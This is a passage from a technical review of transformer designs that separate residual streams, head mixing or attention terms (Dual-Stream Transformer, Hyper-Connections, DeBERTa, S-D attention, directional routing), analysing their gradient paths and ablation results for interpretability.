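$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_k} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial T_{k+1}}\,\frac{\partial T_{k+1}}{\partial \theta_k} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial C_{k+1}}\,\frac{\partial C_{k+1}}{\partial \theta_k}$$

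In frozen mode, $T_{k+1}$ equals $T_0$ and doesn't depend on $\theta_k$, so the first term is zero in every layer. In token-factor mode, the first term is zero only for feed-forward weights, because attention still writes to the token stream.

The next table lists the four ways later parts of the network can use an earlier layer's output, and therefore send gradients back to it.

| Where later parts use the output | Single-stream | Token-factor | Frozen token stream |
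|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer | Attention and feed-forward | Attention and feed-forward | Attention and feed-forward |
| Queries and keys | Attention and feed-forward | Attention and feed-forward | Attention and feed-forward |
| Feed-forward inputs | Attention and feed-forward | Attention and feed-forward | Attention and feed-forward |
| Values | Attention and feed-forward | Attention only | Neither |

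So the two-stream modes remove only paths through the values. In token-factor mode, a later head can't carry a feed-forward result to another position, although that result can affect where the head attends. In the frozen mode, the same limit also applies to the results of earlier attention, so every head in every layer carries information directly from the token embeddings.

This rules out relays, in which one head moves information from position 1 to position 2 and a later head moves it to position 3. Induction heads could still form, because an earlier head can write the preceding token's identity into the context stream for the induction head's keys to use. The value to be copied comes straight from the embedding.

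The remaining paths are enough for self-repair, even in the frozen mode. Later layers can respond to the removal of an earlier one because queries, keys and feed-forward inputs all depend on the context stream, which contains everything earlier layers wrote.

### What "frozen" means

A second paper, *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence* (Kerce and Fox, 2026), states in its main text that the frozen stream receives no gradient updates. But its appendix specifies that "frozen" means that no layer adds to the stream, and that all the weights train. The equations contain no stop-gradient.

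The loss therefore does send a gradient into the token stream. That gradient bypasses every layer and goes directly to the embedding weights, which receive it through the values, queries, keys and feed-forward inputs of every layer and through the output layer. If the output layer also uses the embedding weights to score tokens, as in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision* (Kerce, 2026), those weights receive another gradient from the scores.

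That last paper, which studies training every layer to predict the target, also defines the frozen mode differently. Its values come from $T + C$. Adding its two update rules together gives

$$T_{\ell+1} + C_{\ell+1} = (T_\ell + C_\ell) + A_\ell + F_\ell$$

and since every component reads only the sum, this is an ordinary transformer. Freezing the token stream then changes how the researcher describes the state but removes no gradient path. The restriction on values is what makes the frozen mode of *The Dual-Stream Transformer* a different network.

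### Write restrictions and stop-gradients

A small example shows how a write restriction differs from a stop-gradient. Suppose the embedding is a single trainable number, $t = 1$. Layer 1 adds $ut$ to the state, with $u = 0.5$. Layer 2 adds $v$ times the value it reads, with $v = 1$. The output is the sum of the embedding and what the two layers add. In an ordinary network, layer 2 reads $t + ut$, so the output is $t + ut + v(t + ut) = 3$.

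The table compares this network with three others. The gradients are those of the output, which training would multiply by the error.

| Design | Output | Gradient for $u$ | Gradient for $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Frozen token stream: layer 2 reads only $t$ | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Stop-gradient on $ut$ where layer 2 reads it | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Frozen token stream with a stop-gradient after the embedding | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |

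The frozen stream and the stop-gradient on $ut$ give the same gradients for $u$ and $t$, but only the stop-gradient leaves the output unchanged. Comparing a frozen-stream model with an ordinary transformer therefore can't separate the effect of the gradients from that of the forward pass. Separating them would require a third model that keeps the ordinary forward pass but blocks the same gradients, and *The Dual-Stream Transformer* doesn't include one.

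### How far heads may mix

The design also limits how heads combine their results. Kerce and Fox call this channelised mixing. They divide each stream into equal slices, one per head, so a stream of 512 numbers with 8 heads has slices of 64 numbers. A developer can then choose one of four rules for each matrix that produces values, combines the heads' outputs, or leads into or out of the feed-forward neurons. The parameter counts are for one $512 \times 512$ matrix.

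| Mixing | What the matrix can do | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Pass every slice through unchanged | 0 |
| Independent | Transform each slice separately | 32,768 |
| Kronecker | Add up whole slices, each multiplied by one number | 64 |
| Dense | Combine all the numbers freely | 262,144 |

Suppose two heads have the slices (1, 2) and (3, 4). Kronecker mixing can add half of the second slice to the first, giving (2.5, 4), but it can't swap the two numbers within a slice. Independent mixing can turn (1, 2) into (2, 1), but the result can't depend on the 3 or the 4.

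The example shows that independent mixing is not a special case of Kronecker mixing, although *The Dual-Stream Transformer* presents it as one when it arranges the four rules in a nested series. The only matrices that fit both rules are those that multiply each slice by a single number.

Mixing limits remove gradient paths between slices, and write restrictions remove them between streams. Neither needs a stop-gradient, and a developer can use one without the other. Heads are still not fully separated, because queries and keys always use dense matrices. Even if every other matrix is independent, what one head writes can change where any later head attends, and gradients flow back along the same path.

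Ordinary layer normalisation would also connect the slices. It rescales the whole vector by the spread of its numbers, so a large value in one slice shrinks the values in the others. Inside the layers, the model normalises each slice separately, which prevents this.

### What the restrictions cost

The researchers trained six-layer models on school materials in mathematics, science and reading. The models had about 23 million parameters and 6 heads according to the main text, but about 29 million parameters according to the abstract and appendix, and the appendix lists 8 heads. In the first experiment, the researchers varied the mixing.

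| Attention mixing | Feed-forward mixing | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 2.42 | – |
| Kronecker | Dense | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Independent | Dense | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Independent | Independent | 2.62 | 7.9% |

The loss increase of 0.20 in the last row means the model assigns the correct next token about 18% less probability on average. For Kronecker mixing, the reduction is about 6%.

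The researchers conclude from the jump in loss in the last row that mixing matters more in the feed-forward layers than in attention. But the models with independent mixing are also smaller, which could explain much of the higher loss. With the appendix's settings, independent mixing removes about 3 million weights from attention and another 11 million from the feed-forward layers.

A second experiment kept Kronecker mixing in attention and compared the three modes. The loss was 2.58 for the single stream, 2.67 for token-factor mode and 2.66 for the frozen token stream. Splitting the state raised the loss by 3–3.5%, and freezing the token stream did not raise it further. This increase is in addition to the one from limiting mixing, because the dense model in the first experiment already had two streams. In their second paper, Kerce and Fox report that a frozen stream with dense mixing raised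 the loss by 1.6% in a model trained on simple children's stories.

These figures are rough. The paper reports no repeated runs, so a difference of 0.01 between modes is little evidence that one is better. The main text gives the mixing results for token-factor mode, while the appendix gives identical figures for the frozen mode. A six-head model with Kronecker attention has a loss of 2.48 in one experiment and 2.84 in another, even though both use the same vocabulary size and number of passes through the data, so only comparisons within one experiment are safe.

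### Heads that attend to a single token

In another test, the researchers multiplied every attention score in the trained models by up to 16 before the softmax, which makes each head take nearly all its information from one token. The loss rose smoothly, by 16% with Kronecker mixing, 20% with dense mixing and 27% with independent mixing.

They take this as evidence that the models learned to select particular tokens and don't depend on blending many. The dense model held up almost as well as the Kronecker one, so limits on mixing can't be the main reason the models held up. All these models had a frozen token stream, and the test included no ordinary transformer for comparison, so it can't show whether the separate streams helped.

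They attribute the advantage of Kronecker mixing to heads making up for each other's bad selections, but they didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the Kronecker model has some of the redundancy that makes single heads hard to control.

Attention patterns also differed more between heads when there were more heads. On a scale where 0 means identical patterns, the average difference rose from 0.42 with 4 heads to 0.85 with 16. The researchers didn't repeat this measurement with dense mixing. Heads that attend to different places may also still be able to replace each other.

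### Removing a whole stream

The researchers also trained a token-factor model normally and then removed or replaced one stream.

| Change | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85 | – |
| Token stream set to zero | 3.89 | 36% |
| Token stream replaced with random token embeddings | 3.65 | 28% |
| Context stream set to zero | 3.12 | 9.5% |

In the token stream, zeros do more damage (a 36% increase) than random embeddings (28%), although the paper states the opposite while citing the same figures. Random embeddings still do a lot of damage, so the model needs the right content in that stream. The extra damage from zeros may occur because later parts of the network have never received a zero vector there.

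The paper doesn't specify where in the network the ablation happens. If the token stream were zero from the first layer, the model would have no information about the text, because the context stream also starts at zero. A model that predicted from token frequencies alone would normally have a loss well above 3.89, so the ablation probably happens at or near the output.

The streams contain different information, but the test doesn't show interventionability. It measures only the overall loss, not whether an intervention can change a target behaviour while preserving others. It also needs a comparison with an ordinary transformer, where a researcher could likewise subtract either the embeddings and attention outputs or the feed-forward outputs from the residual stream near the output and see whether the damage differs.

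### Separating prediction from memory

Another 2026 design splits the state by purpose. At each position, an ordinary transformer uses the same vectors to predict the next token and to supply keys and values for later positions. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, argue that these jobs compete. They show the conflict by splitting the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Bigl[\, \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i + \sum_{j>i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j \Bigr]$$

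Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on the prediction at position $i$, $N$ is the number of predictions, and $\theta_i$ is the model's weights as used at position $i$. The first term improves the prediction at position $i$, and the second improves what that position stores for later predictions.

The model inserts the same extra token after every text token and makes all its predictions at these extra positions. It discards the extra positions' keys and values after 64 tokens but keeps those of the text positions. Gradients from a loss more than 64 tokens later can therefore directly reach only the text positions.

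The separation is partial. An extra position reads the text token before it, and the design has no stop-gradient, so the prediction loss also trains the text stream. The two streams also share weights, so an update from either one changes both.

Monea and colleagues trained models of five sizes on 20 billion tokens of educational web pages. They also trained two variants, both with the extra tokens, to find out why the design works. The "delayed state" model recombines the two jobs by making its predictions and storing its long-term memory at the extra positions. The "double memory" model keeps the keys and values of both kinds of position.

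| Model | Loss at 53 million parameters | Loss at 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 3.107 | 2.458 |
| Delayed state | 3.086 | 2.410 |
| Double memory | 3.073 | 2.411 |
| State-prediction separation | 3.065 | 2.390 |

The separated model had the lowest loss at every size and scored 2.3 to 3.1 percentage points higher than the ordinary transformer on standard tasks. But much of the gain came from the extra computation. At 1.7 billion parameters, the separated model reduced loss by 0.068, and the delayed-state model achieved 0.048 of that, leaving 0.020 for the separation. This may understate the effect of separation, because the text positions in the delayed-state model still work as a short-term memory that makes no predictions. In a check with three runs per method at 131 million parameters, the separated model's loss was 0.015 lower than the delayed-state model's,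 a statistically significant difference.

The extra tokens nearly double the computation per training token in the largest model. With total computation held equal, ordinary transformers did better when that total was small, and the separated design did slightly better only at the largest totals. The separated design also generated text 6–10% more slowly.

To check that the gradients had changed, the researchers compared the gradient from a prediction $k$ tokens ahead with the gradient from the current prediction:

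$$r(k) = \frac{\lVert \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_{i+k} \rVert}{\lVert \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i \rVert}$$

They computed this ratio up to 512 tokens ahead. It was higher at the text positions than in an ordinary transformer at every distance, and lower at the extra positions. Later predictions had come to depend on the text stream as a memory, and cutting the long-term memory to 64 tokens after training did 1.4 to 2.2 times as much damage to this model as to the delayed-state model.

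This split improved performance, unlike the one in the Dual-Stream Transformer, so separate streams don't necessarily make a model worse. It also changed the gradients without any masks. But the attention pattern and the amount of computation changed too, and the researchers didn't test whether anyone could alter one behaviour through one stream.

### Parallel streams without assigned roles

Hyper-Connections, which Defa Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, replace the residual stream with several streams and let training decide how to use them. If $X_s$ is stream $s$ and $F$ is a layer's computation, each layer performs the update

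$$X_s' = \sum_r M_{sr} X_r + b_s\,F\Bigl(\sum_r a_r X_r\Bigr)$$

The weight $a_r$ sets how much the layer reads from each stream, $b_s$ sets how much it writes to each, and $M_{sr}$ sets how much the streams mix. The network recomputes all these weights for each token. A later version, Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections, requires the entries of $M$ to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1. Mixing then averages the streams and can't amplify them from layer to layer.

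The gradient that reaches the layer's output is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial F} = \sum_s b_s\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial X_s'}$$

Every stream contributes to this gradient in proportion to its write weight. The design does not remove any path, though training can weaken one by making a weight small.

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, tested whether the streams in such a model are redundant. They trained a 781-million-parameter model with four streams, numbered 0 to 3. At a given layer, they set two streams to zero and measured how far the model's predictions moved, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They then restored one of the two streams and calculated the share of the damage that this undid:

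$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{KL with one stream restored}}{\text{KL with both streams removed}}$$

These tests held the read, write and mixing weights at their values from the normal run, so the model couldn't compensate by changing its routing. The table gives the average recovery over all layers.

| Stream still removed | Stream 0 restored | Stream 1 restored | Stream 2 restored | Stream 3 restored |
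|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 58.7% | 74.8% | 66.5% |
| 1 | 84.4% | – | 81.1% | 82.4% |
| 2 | 80.6% | 58.5% | – | 71.5% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 66.6% | 72.8% | – |

Peng and colleagues call streams 0 and 2 redundant because each can make up for much of the other's absence. Streams 1 and 3 are less evenly matched, since restoring stream 3 undid 82.4% of the damage to that pair, while restoring stream 1 undid 66.6%. Yet the streams within each pair contained similar vectors in the middle layers, so similar contents don't make two streams interchangeable. The same is true of heads with similar attention patterns.

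The recovery score can overstate redundancy because, for small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. Suppose two streams each supply half of the same signal. Restoring one halves the change, which leaves about a quarter of the divergence. The recovery score is then about 75%, even though neither stream can supply the whole signal. Streams 0 and 2 have scores close to this. For every pair, the two recoveries add up to between 138% and 155%, so the "redundant" pair differs only modestly from the others.

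The model was also weak. It was trained on about 3.2 billion tokens, and only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts passed a check that it could answer them. The researchers therefore measured changes to the whole distribution of next tokens, which doesn't show whether removing a stream affects a particular fact or skill.

### How one stream takes over

The streams in Hyper-Connections normally start as copies of the token embedding. Swapping two of them, along with their weights, leaves the model's output unchanged, so nothing in the design gives them different roles. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, found that training breaks this symmetry, but mostly by favouring one stream.

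In the main four-stream model, the layers took most of their input from one stream and wrote most of their output back to it. From layer 4 onward, that stream also contained most of the interpretable features the researchers could identify. They suggest this results from a feedback loop in which a stream that receives slightly more output grows larger, contributes more to what later layers read, and then receives more output again.

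Mixing between streams was strong only in the early layers. When the researchers trained models with mixing switched off in five of every six layers, validation perplexity (the exponential of the loss) went from 26.22 to 25.93 in the medium model and from 24.51 to 24.54 in the large one. The large model did noticeably worse on one other set of texts, where its perplexity rose from 50.95 to 55.15. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) also reports little mixing in many layers when Hyper-Connections are added to a model for fine-tuning, though other layers mixed all the streams.

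Alimaskina and colleagues reduced the imbalance by multiplying each stream's starting vector by its own set of trainable numbers, initially close to 1. This small initial difference between streams lowered perplexity to 25.65 in the medium model and 24.29 in the large one. Training still determined what each stream would do, whereas *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) assigns the roles directly by training different streams on different objectives.

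## Does disentangled attention make components separable?

DeBERTa, a language model from Microsoft, separates what a word is from where it appears within the attention score, whereas separate streams divide up what a network stores. He, Liu and colleagues call this disentangled attention in *DeBERTa* (2020). The model reads a whole text at once and learns by filling in masked words. Its predecessor, BERT, adds a position vector to each word's embedding at the input, so every later layer receives the two already mixed.

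Developers still use DeBERTa widely, for instance as the basis of reward models, which rate other models' answers. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), its design lets the model learn "independently" how meaning and position contribute to attention. This is true of the formula for the attention score, but much less true of training.

### Three terms in one score

DeBERTa has a content vector for each token, which plays the part of the residual stream, and a separate set of vectors for relative positions. There is one position vector for each distance between two tokens, up to a maximum of about 512 in either direction. The score with which token $i$ attends to token $j$ is

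$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i\cdot k_j + q_i\cdot r_{\delta(i,j)} + k_j\cdot u_{\delta(j,i)}}{\sqrt{3d}}$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and key computed from the content vectors, $r$ and $u$ are a key and a query computed from the position vectors, $\delta$ gives the distance between the two words, and $d$ is the length of each vector. The content-to-content term, $q_i\cdot k_j$, compares the two words. The content-to-position term, $q_i\cdot r$, raises or lowers the score for each distance depending on the attending word. The position-to-content term, $k_j\cdot u$, adjusts the score for each attended word depending on its distance.

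Ordinary attention divides its scores by $\sqrt{d}$. A sum of three independent terms of similar size has three times the variance of one, so dividing by $\sqrt{3d}$ keeps the scores in the usual range. He and colleagues report that this scaling matters for stable training, especially in large models.

Multiplying everything out would also give a position-to-position term, $u\cdot r$, which would be a single number for each distance, whatever the words. He et al. leave it out because it adds little information when positions are relative. But it is the only term with no content vector, so without it, a head that should always attend to the previous word has to get that preference from something all the content vectors share.

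### Deleting one term

Suppose a text contains the word "deep" and, much later, the phrase "the deep learning". The word "learning" attends to three tokens, and $d$ is 3, so the divisor is $\sqrt{9} = 3$. Its query is (1, 2, 0) and the content key of "deep" is (1, 1, 1), so the content-to-content term is 3. The position key for the word immediately before is (2, 1, 0), so the content-to-position term is 4. The position query for that distance is (1, 1, 0), so the position-to-content term, which uses the content key of "deep", is 2. The score is (3 + 4 + 2)/3 = 3.

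The table includes made-up values for the other two tokens. The last two rows show the attention weights after the softmax.

| | Adjacent "deep" | "the" | Earlier "deep" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-to-content | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Content-to-position | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Position-to-content | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Score (sum divided by 3) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Attention weight | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Weight without content-to-position | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.29 |

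Deleting the content-to-position term leaves the score of the earlier "deep" unchanged, but its attention weight nearly triples. The weight of "the" rises even though its score falls. The softmax makes the weights sum to one, so the weight that the adjacent word loses goes to the other words. The terms are simply added in the score, but each term's effect on the weights depends on the other terms.

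A deletion aimed at position also changes the mixture of words that the head writes into the content vector, which alters content in every later layer.

### Gradients that cross between the terms

Let $g_{ij}$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the score $s_{ij}$. Differentiating the score gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial q_i} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3d}}\sum_j g_{ij}\,\bigl(k_j + r_{\delta(i,j)}\bigr), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial k_j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3d}}\sum_i g_{ij}\,\bigl(q_i + u_{\delta(j,i)}\bigr)$$

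The content query receives a gradient from the position key, and the content key receives one from the position query. Both gradients flow back through the content vectors into every earlier layer. The gradient for $r$ contains $q_i$, so the words in the training text also shape the position vectors.

In the example, the positional part of the derivative of the adjacent word's score with respect to the query is (2, 1, 0)/3. If training moves the query by 0.3 times that vector, the query becomes (1.2, 2.1, 0). This raises the content-to-content term for both occurrences of "deep" from 3 to 3.3, so an update based on position also changes how the head matches words by content.

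A stop-gradient on $q_i$ and $k_j$ in the two positional terms would block this path without changing any score. The terms still wouldn't be fully independent in training, because the size of $g_{ij}$ depends on the attention weights, which depend on all three terms.

DeBERTa separates the gradients for content and position somewhat better than BERT. BERT adds the word and position embeddings together at the input, so at any one position both receive the same gradient. In DeBERTa, the two gradients differ because content and position enter the attention score in different places.

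To save parameters, the largest DeBERTa models give up part of this separation by using the same matrices to compute content and position queries, and likewise for keys. He and colleagues tested this change in a smaller model, where it cut the parameter count from 134 million to 120 million and left accuracy almost the same. Editing one of the shared matrices would change all three terms. A later version, *DeBERTaV3* (2021), uses gradient-disentangled embedding sharing, which separates the gradients of two networks that are trained together and share word embeddings. It does not separate the gradients of content and position.

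### A position stream that no layer writes to

DeBERTa's relative-position vectors already form something close to a separate stream. All layers share one set of these vectors, and each layer projects them through its own matrices. The vectors stay fixed during the forward pass, and no layer adds them to the content vectors. Each head also computes its values from content alone, so a position vector can influence where the head attends but never becomes part of the head's output.

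This resembles the frozen token stream, except that it holds distances instead of words and never reaches the output. Its vectors are trainable and receive gradients from every layer. Information about word order still gets into the content vectors indirectly. For example, a head that always attends to the previous word adds information about that word to the current word's content vector.

DeBERTa adds absolute position after all the ordinary layers, in a small decoder that predicts the masked words. The DeBERTa paper illustrates why with the sentence "a new store opened beside the new mall", with "store" and "mall" masked. Both words follow "new", so their immediate surroundings look alike, and it helps to know which comes near the start of the sentence. The model forms the decoder's queries by adding absolute-position vectors to the content vectors, so at that point it does mix position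 and content in a single vector, much as BERT does at the input.

### What DeBERTa's ablations measured

He et al. trained new versions of the base model, each without one component, then fine-tuned them on standard tasks. These included MNLI, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another; SQuAD 2.0, which involves answering questions about a passage; and RACE, which consists of school reading exams.

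| Model | MNLI accuracy | SQuAD 2.0 F1 | RACE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DeBERTa | 86.3 | 82.5 | 71.7 |
| Without content-to-position | 85.9 | 81.3 | 69.3 |
| Without position-to-content | 86.0 | 80.8 | 69.6 |
| Without the absolute-position decoder | 86.1 | 81.3 | 70.3 |
| RoBERTa, retrained for comparison | 84.9 | 79.5 | 66.8 |

Each component improves the model a little. But these scores come from models trained without one of the terms, which learned to use the other two. They don't show what would happen if someone deleted a term from a finished DeBERTa, which relies on all three. The scores also cover whole tasks, so they don't separate a target behaviour from the behaviour an edit should spare.

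A proper test would be easy to set up because the terms are separate in the formula. A researcher could multiply the content-to-position term in a trained model by a number between 0 and 1, then measure how much the model's sensitivity to word order and its knowledge of word meaning each change. No published study appears to have done this. Kerce and Fox argue that DeBERTa's coupled gradients rule out clean edits, but they did not train a DeBERTa model.

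### Separating position all the way through

The closest work to an intervention study concerns a different model. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski, 2026) describes a six-layer encoder that keeps 720 numbers per token for meaning and 48 for absolute position. Each attention score is the sum of a semantic term, an absolute-position term and a learned bias for relative distance. Unlike in DeBERTa, the absolute-position stream has its own values and normalisation, and the layers update it. The two streams interact directly only in the feed-forward layers, which read both and write to each separately.

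The output layer takes only the semantic stream as input, so the position numbers that leave the last layer receive no gradient from the loss. Earlier position numbers still receive gradient through attention and the feed-forward layers. The model performed about as well as ordinary encoders on standard tasks, averaging 0.78 on the GLUE language benchmark compared with 0.79 for the best of them.

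Lequeu and colleagues then ablated one kind of information at a time and measured how much each head depended on it. Nearly all the heads relied mainly on either absolute position or meaning, and only those that relied on meaning used relative distance. This division is cleaner than the DeBERTa formula guarantees, but it doesn't show that editing one group of heads would spare the abilities that depend on the other group.

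The position stream also came to carry information about document structure. At the start, two directions held 94.1% of the variance in its 48-dimensional position vectors, compared with 23.4% in a model that mixed position with meaning. In later layers, the stream grouped the tokens of each sentence together. The feed-forward layers made this possible by letting tokens such as line breaks update the stream. Deleting the stream to remove position would therefore also remove information about sentences and paragraphs.

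In the comparison model that added absolute position to the word embeddings, most of this structural information disappeared in the final layer. The researchers attribute this to pressure from the word-prediction objective, which isn't applied to the output of the separate position stream. If they are right, whether the information remains depends on where the training objective is applied as well as on how the model computes attention.

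### Rotary positions and latent attention

Many newer language models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the attention score depends on the distance between them. *You Need Better Attention Priors* (2026) points out that the positional effect then grows with the lengths of the query and key vectors. A separate bias for each distance would have an effect that doesn't depend on these lengths. In DeBERTa, each positional term grows with the length of only one content vector.

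*Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding* (Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) modifies RoPE to remove this entanglement. The modified version did far better than RoPE on a test that requires finding an item by position alone or by content alone. It also lowered the loss of language models with 124 million to 774 million parameters. The researchers reported these gains in performance but did not claim that the models were easier to edit.

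Multi-head latent attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its V2 model, separates position for another reason. A language model normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it writes, which takes a lot of memory. Latent attention stores one short compressed vector per token and recomputes the content part of the keys, and all the values, from it. Position travels in a second part of each key, which gets the rotation. Joining the two parts end to end makes the score a sum:

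$$q_i\cdot k_j = q_i^{\text{content}}\cdot k_j^{\text{content}} + q_i^{\text{position}}\cdot k_j^{\text{position}}$$

Both parts of the key come from the same residual stream, so both send gradients back into it. The "position" part can also carry content, because the model computes it from the token's full residual vector before applying the rotation.

*Through the Bottleneck* (S, Sojitra and Chauhan, 2026) examines a 114-million-parameter model of this type. The researchers divided the text into 16 stretches and trained simple classifiers to tell which one a token came from. At layer 12, the classifier was right 21.7% of the time from the compressed vector and 37.2% from the residual stream. Chance is 6.25%, so the compressed vector still contains a good deal of positional information, though the researchers call 21.7% barely above chance. They did not edit the compressed vector to see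 what would change.

### Splitting scores into mutual and directional parts

Little evidence so far suggests that a sum of terms makes components separable, but two studies from 2026 suggest that the form of attention can change how a network responds to interventions. Both use the word "routing", but neither masks gradients.

In *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention*, Jamil and Kapadia (2026) use the fact that any table of scores between tokens is the sum of a symmetric part, which they call filtering, and an antisymmetric part, which they call routing. If token A's score for B is 5 and B's score for A is 1, the filtering part is 3 in both directions, and the routing part is +2 from A to B and −2 from B to A.

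Their S-D attention keeps these apart by design. If $P_{ij}$ is the ordinary score, the new scores are

$$L_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_{ji}}{2} \quad (i \neq j), \qquad L_{ii} = -d_i$$

where $d_i$ is a positive number that the model computes for each token. All the scores between different tokens are therefore directional. What remains of filtering is a penalty on each token's attention to itself.

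The researchers trained 125-million-parameter models with both kinds of attention, then simplified layers without retraining. In each simplified layer, they kept only the strongest directional pattern, in which one weighted set of tokens attends to another, and reduced filtering to one number per head. Simplifying the first seven of the twelve layers together raised the S-D model's perplexity by 2.8%. The standard model's perplexity rose by 41% after three layers were simplified and had more than tripled by about the seventh.

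The damage was also more predictable in the S-D model. Its early layers used very simple directional patterns, and its last layer used more complex ones. Simplifying a single layer did more damage where the patterns were more complex, from under 0.1% in each of the first six layers to 55.6% in the last. In the standard model, the damage ranged from 0.1% to 12.9%, with no consistent pattern across layers.

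This is evidence that the form of attention matters, but the comparison is biased towards S-D attention. Simplifying its filtering averages a penalty that was already one number per token, while the same operation on standard attention discards a table of relationships between words. The S-D model in this test also had no layer normalisation, unlike the standard model. When Jamil and Kapadia added normalisation to S-D attention, the orderly increase in complexity disappeared, and they report no simplification test for that version. So the benefit may depend on removing normalisation as much as on the new scores.

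The S-D model also performed worse than standard attention on the validation text. Its perplexity was 37.39 without normalisation and 31.14 with it, compared with 27.87 for standard attention. Simplifying a layer is also a different task from changing one behaviour.

The new scores change the gradients too. If $G$ holds the derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores between different tokens, then

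$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial P_{ij}} = \frac{G_{ij} - G_{ji}}{2}$$

(the $L$ on the left is the loss). Anything that pushes the ordinary score from A to B up pushes the score from B to A down by the same amount. The experiment therefore changed the form of attention and the flow of gradients together.

### Heads that stop mattering

Taylor (2026), in *Directional Routing in Transformers*, gives every attention head four learned directions and lets a small network, the router, decide how strongly to suppress each one. If $o$ is a head's output, $d_k$ is a direction of length 1 and $r_k$ is a number between 0 and 1 from the router, the head passes on

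$$o' = o - \sum_k r_k\,(o\cdot d_k)\,d_k$$

If the output is (3, 4), the only direction is (1, 0) and $r = 0.5$, the result is (1.5, 4). Each layer has one router for all its heads, which takes as input the average of the residual stream over the whole text.

Taylor trained a 433-million-parameter model this way and tested its ability to copy a repeated pattern, the task of induction heads.

| Change to the trained model | Copying accuracy |
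|---|---|
| None | 93.4% |
| Routers switched off | 0.0% |
| Three induction heads removed | 92.5% |
| Control heads removed | 86.6% |

Factual prompts gave a similar result. Switching off the routers reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero on all eight prompts. Removing the head that seemed most important for the answer "Paris" raised that answer's probability to 1.22 times normal. Taylor concludes that the model needs the routers but can do without any single head.

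But the two interventions differ greatly in size. Switching off the routers changes all 144 heads at once and puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, since the average suppression was above 0.5 in every layer. Setting every $r$ to 0.5 instead preserved about 70% of the probability of "Paris". On that prompt, having some suppression mattered more than the router's particular choices. The routers also differ in importance. Switching off the one in layer 9 raised perplexity from 15.0 to 57.6, while switching off either of the first two slightly lowered it.

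Taylor also tried using one fixed setting for the whole model, and the best such setting gave a perplexity of 3,575. This is hard to reconcile with another result, in which disabling routing in all the layers raised the loss by 3.87. Disabling routing is also a fixed setting, but starting from a perplexity of 15, that increase in loss gives a perplexity of only about 720.

The study also does not show that routers made the heads dispensable. Ordinary transformers such as GPT-2 medium have redundant induction heads too. Taylor trained a comparison model without routers but does not report removing heads from it, and trained each model only once.

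The average over the whole text is also a problem because the router's decision depends on later words even when the model is predicting an early one, so it can leak information about the answer. Taylor doesn't discuss this possibility, but leakage would fit the findings that the routers helped most in the first ten positions and that large gains in perplexity brought no improvement on multiple-choice tests. It can't directly explain the collapse on a prompt such as "The capital of France is", where there are no later words.

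One smaller test comes closer to measuring interventionability. Taylor found 25 directions associated with articles such as "the" and overrode the routers' settings for them, which reduced the probability of an article as the next word by 6.2% on 50 held-out texts. The override had the intended effect, though a small one. To show a clean edit, the test would also need to measure the effect on other words and try several strengths of suppression.

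Directional routing also resembles gradient routing more closely than its design suggests. If $h$ is the gradient that reaches $o'$, the gradient that reaches the head's original output is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o} = h - \sum_k r_k\,(h\cdot d_k)\,d_k$$

When the router fully suppresses a single direction on a given text, it blocks both the head's output and its gradient along that direction, for that text only. The router therefore acts as a learned gradient mask that also changes the forward pass. Taylor's results can't show whether the model came to depend on the router because of the masked gradient or the changed forward pass.

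## Which matters more, where gradients flow or how attention is computed?

DeBERTa separates content from position inside the attention score, while Kerce and Fox's design uses a frozen token stream to limit what each layer may write to. In their March 2026 paper, they argue that only the second approach gives researchers parts they can change independently. They describe the difference from DeBERTa as "architectural (where gradients flow), which determines interventionability", rather than a difference in how attention is computed.

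They start from DeBERTa's design, in which every layer adds its results to one shared vector and gradients from every attention term flow back into it. They infer that training mixes information about position and meaning, so position is no longer separate by the middle layers. In their own model, no layer writes to the token stream, so they expect position to stay separate up to the output. This would let a researcher switch off the heads that track position without harming the heads that track meaning.

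DeBERTa's gradients cross between content and position, but Kerce and Fox did not measure whether position dissolves in DeBERTa. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because the last layer uses the same position vectors as the first, so position is still directly available there.

The frozen stream also may not separate position from meaning. Kerce and Fox write that position is in the frozen stream and meaning is in the other, but in their equations the frozen stream contains only token embeddings. A token embedding identifies a word, which has more to do with meaning than with position. The design therefore separates the original input from what the layers compute, and only an experiment can show whether this also separates position from meaning.

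### Four small models

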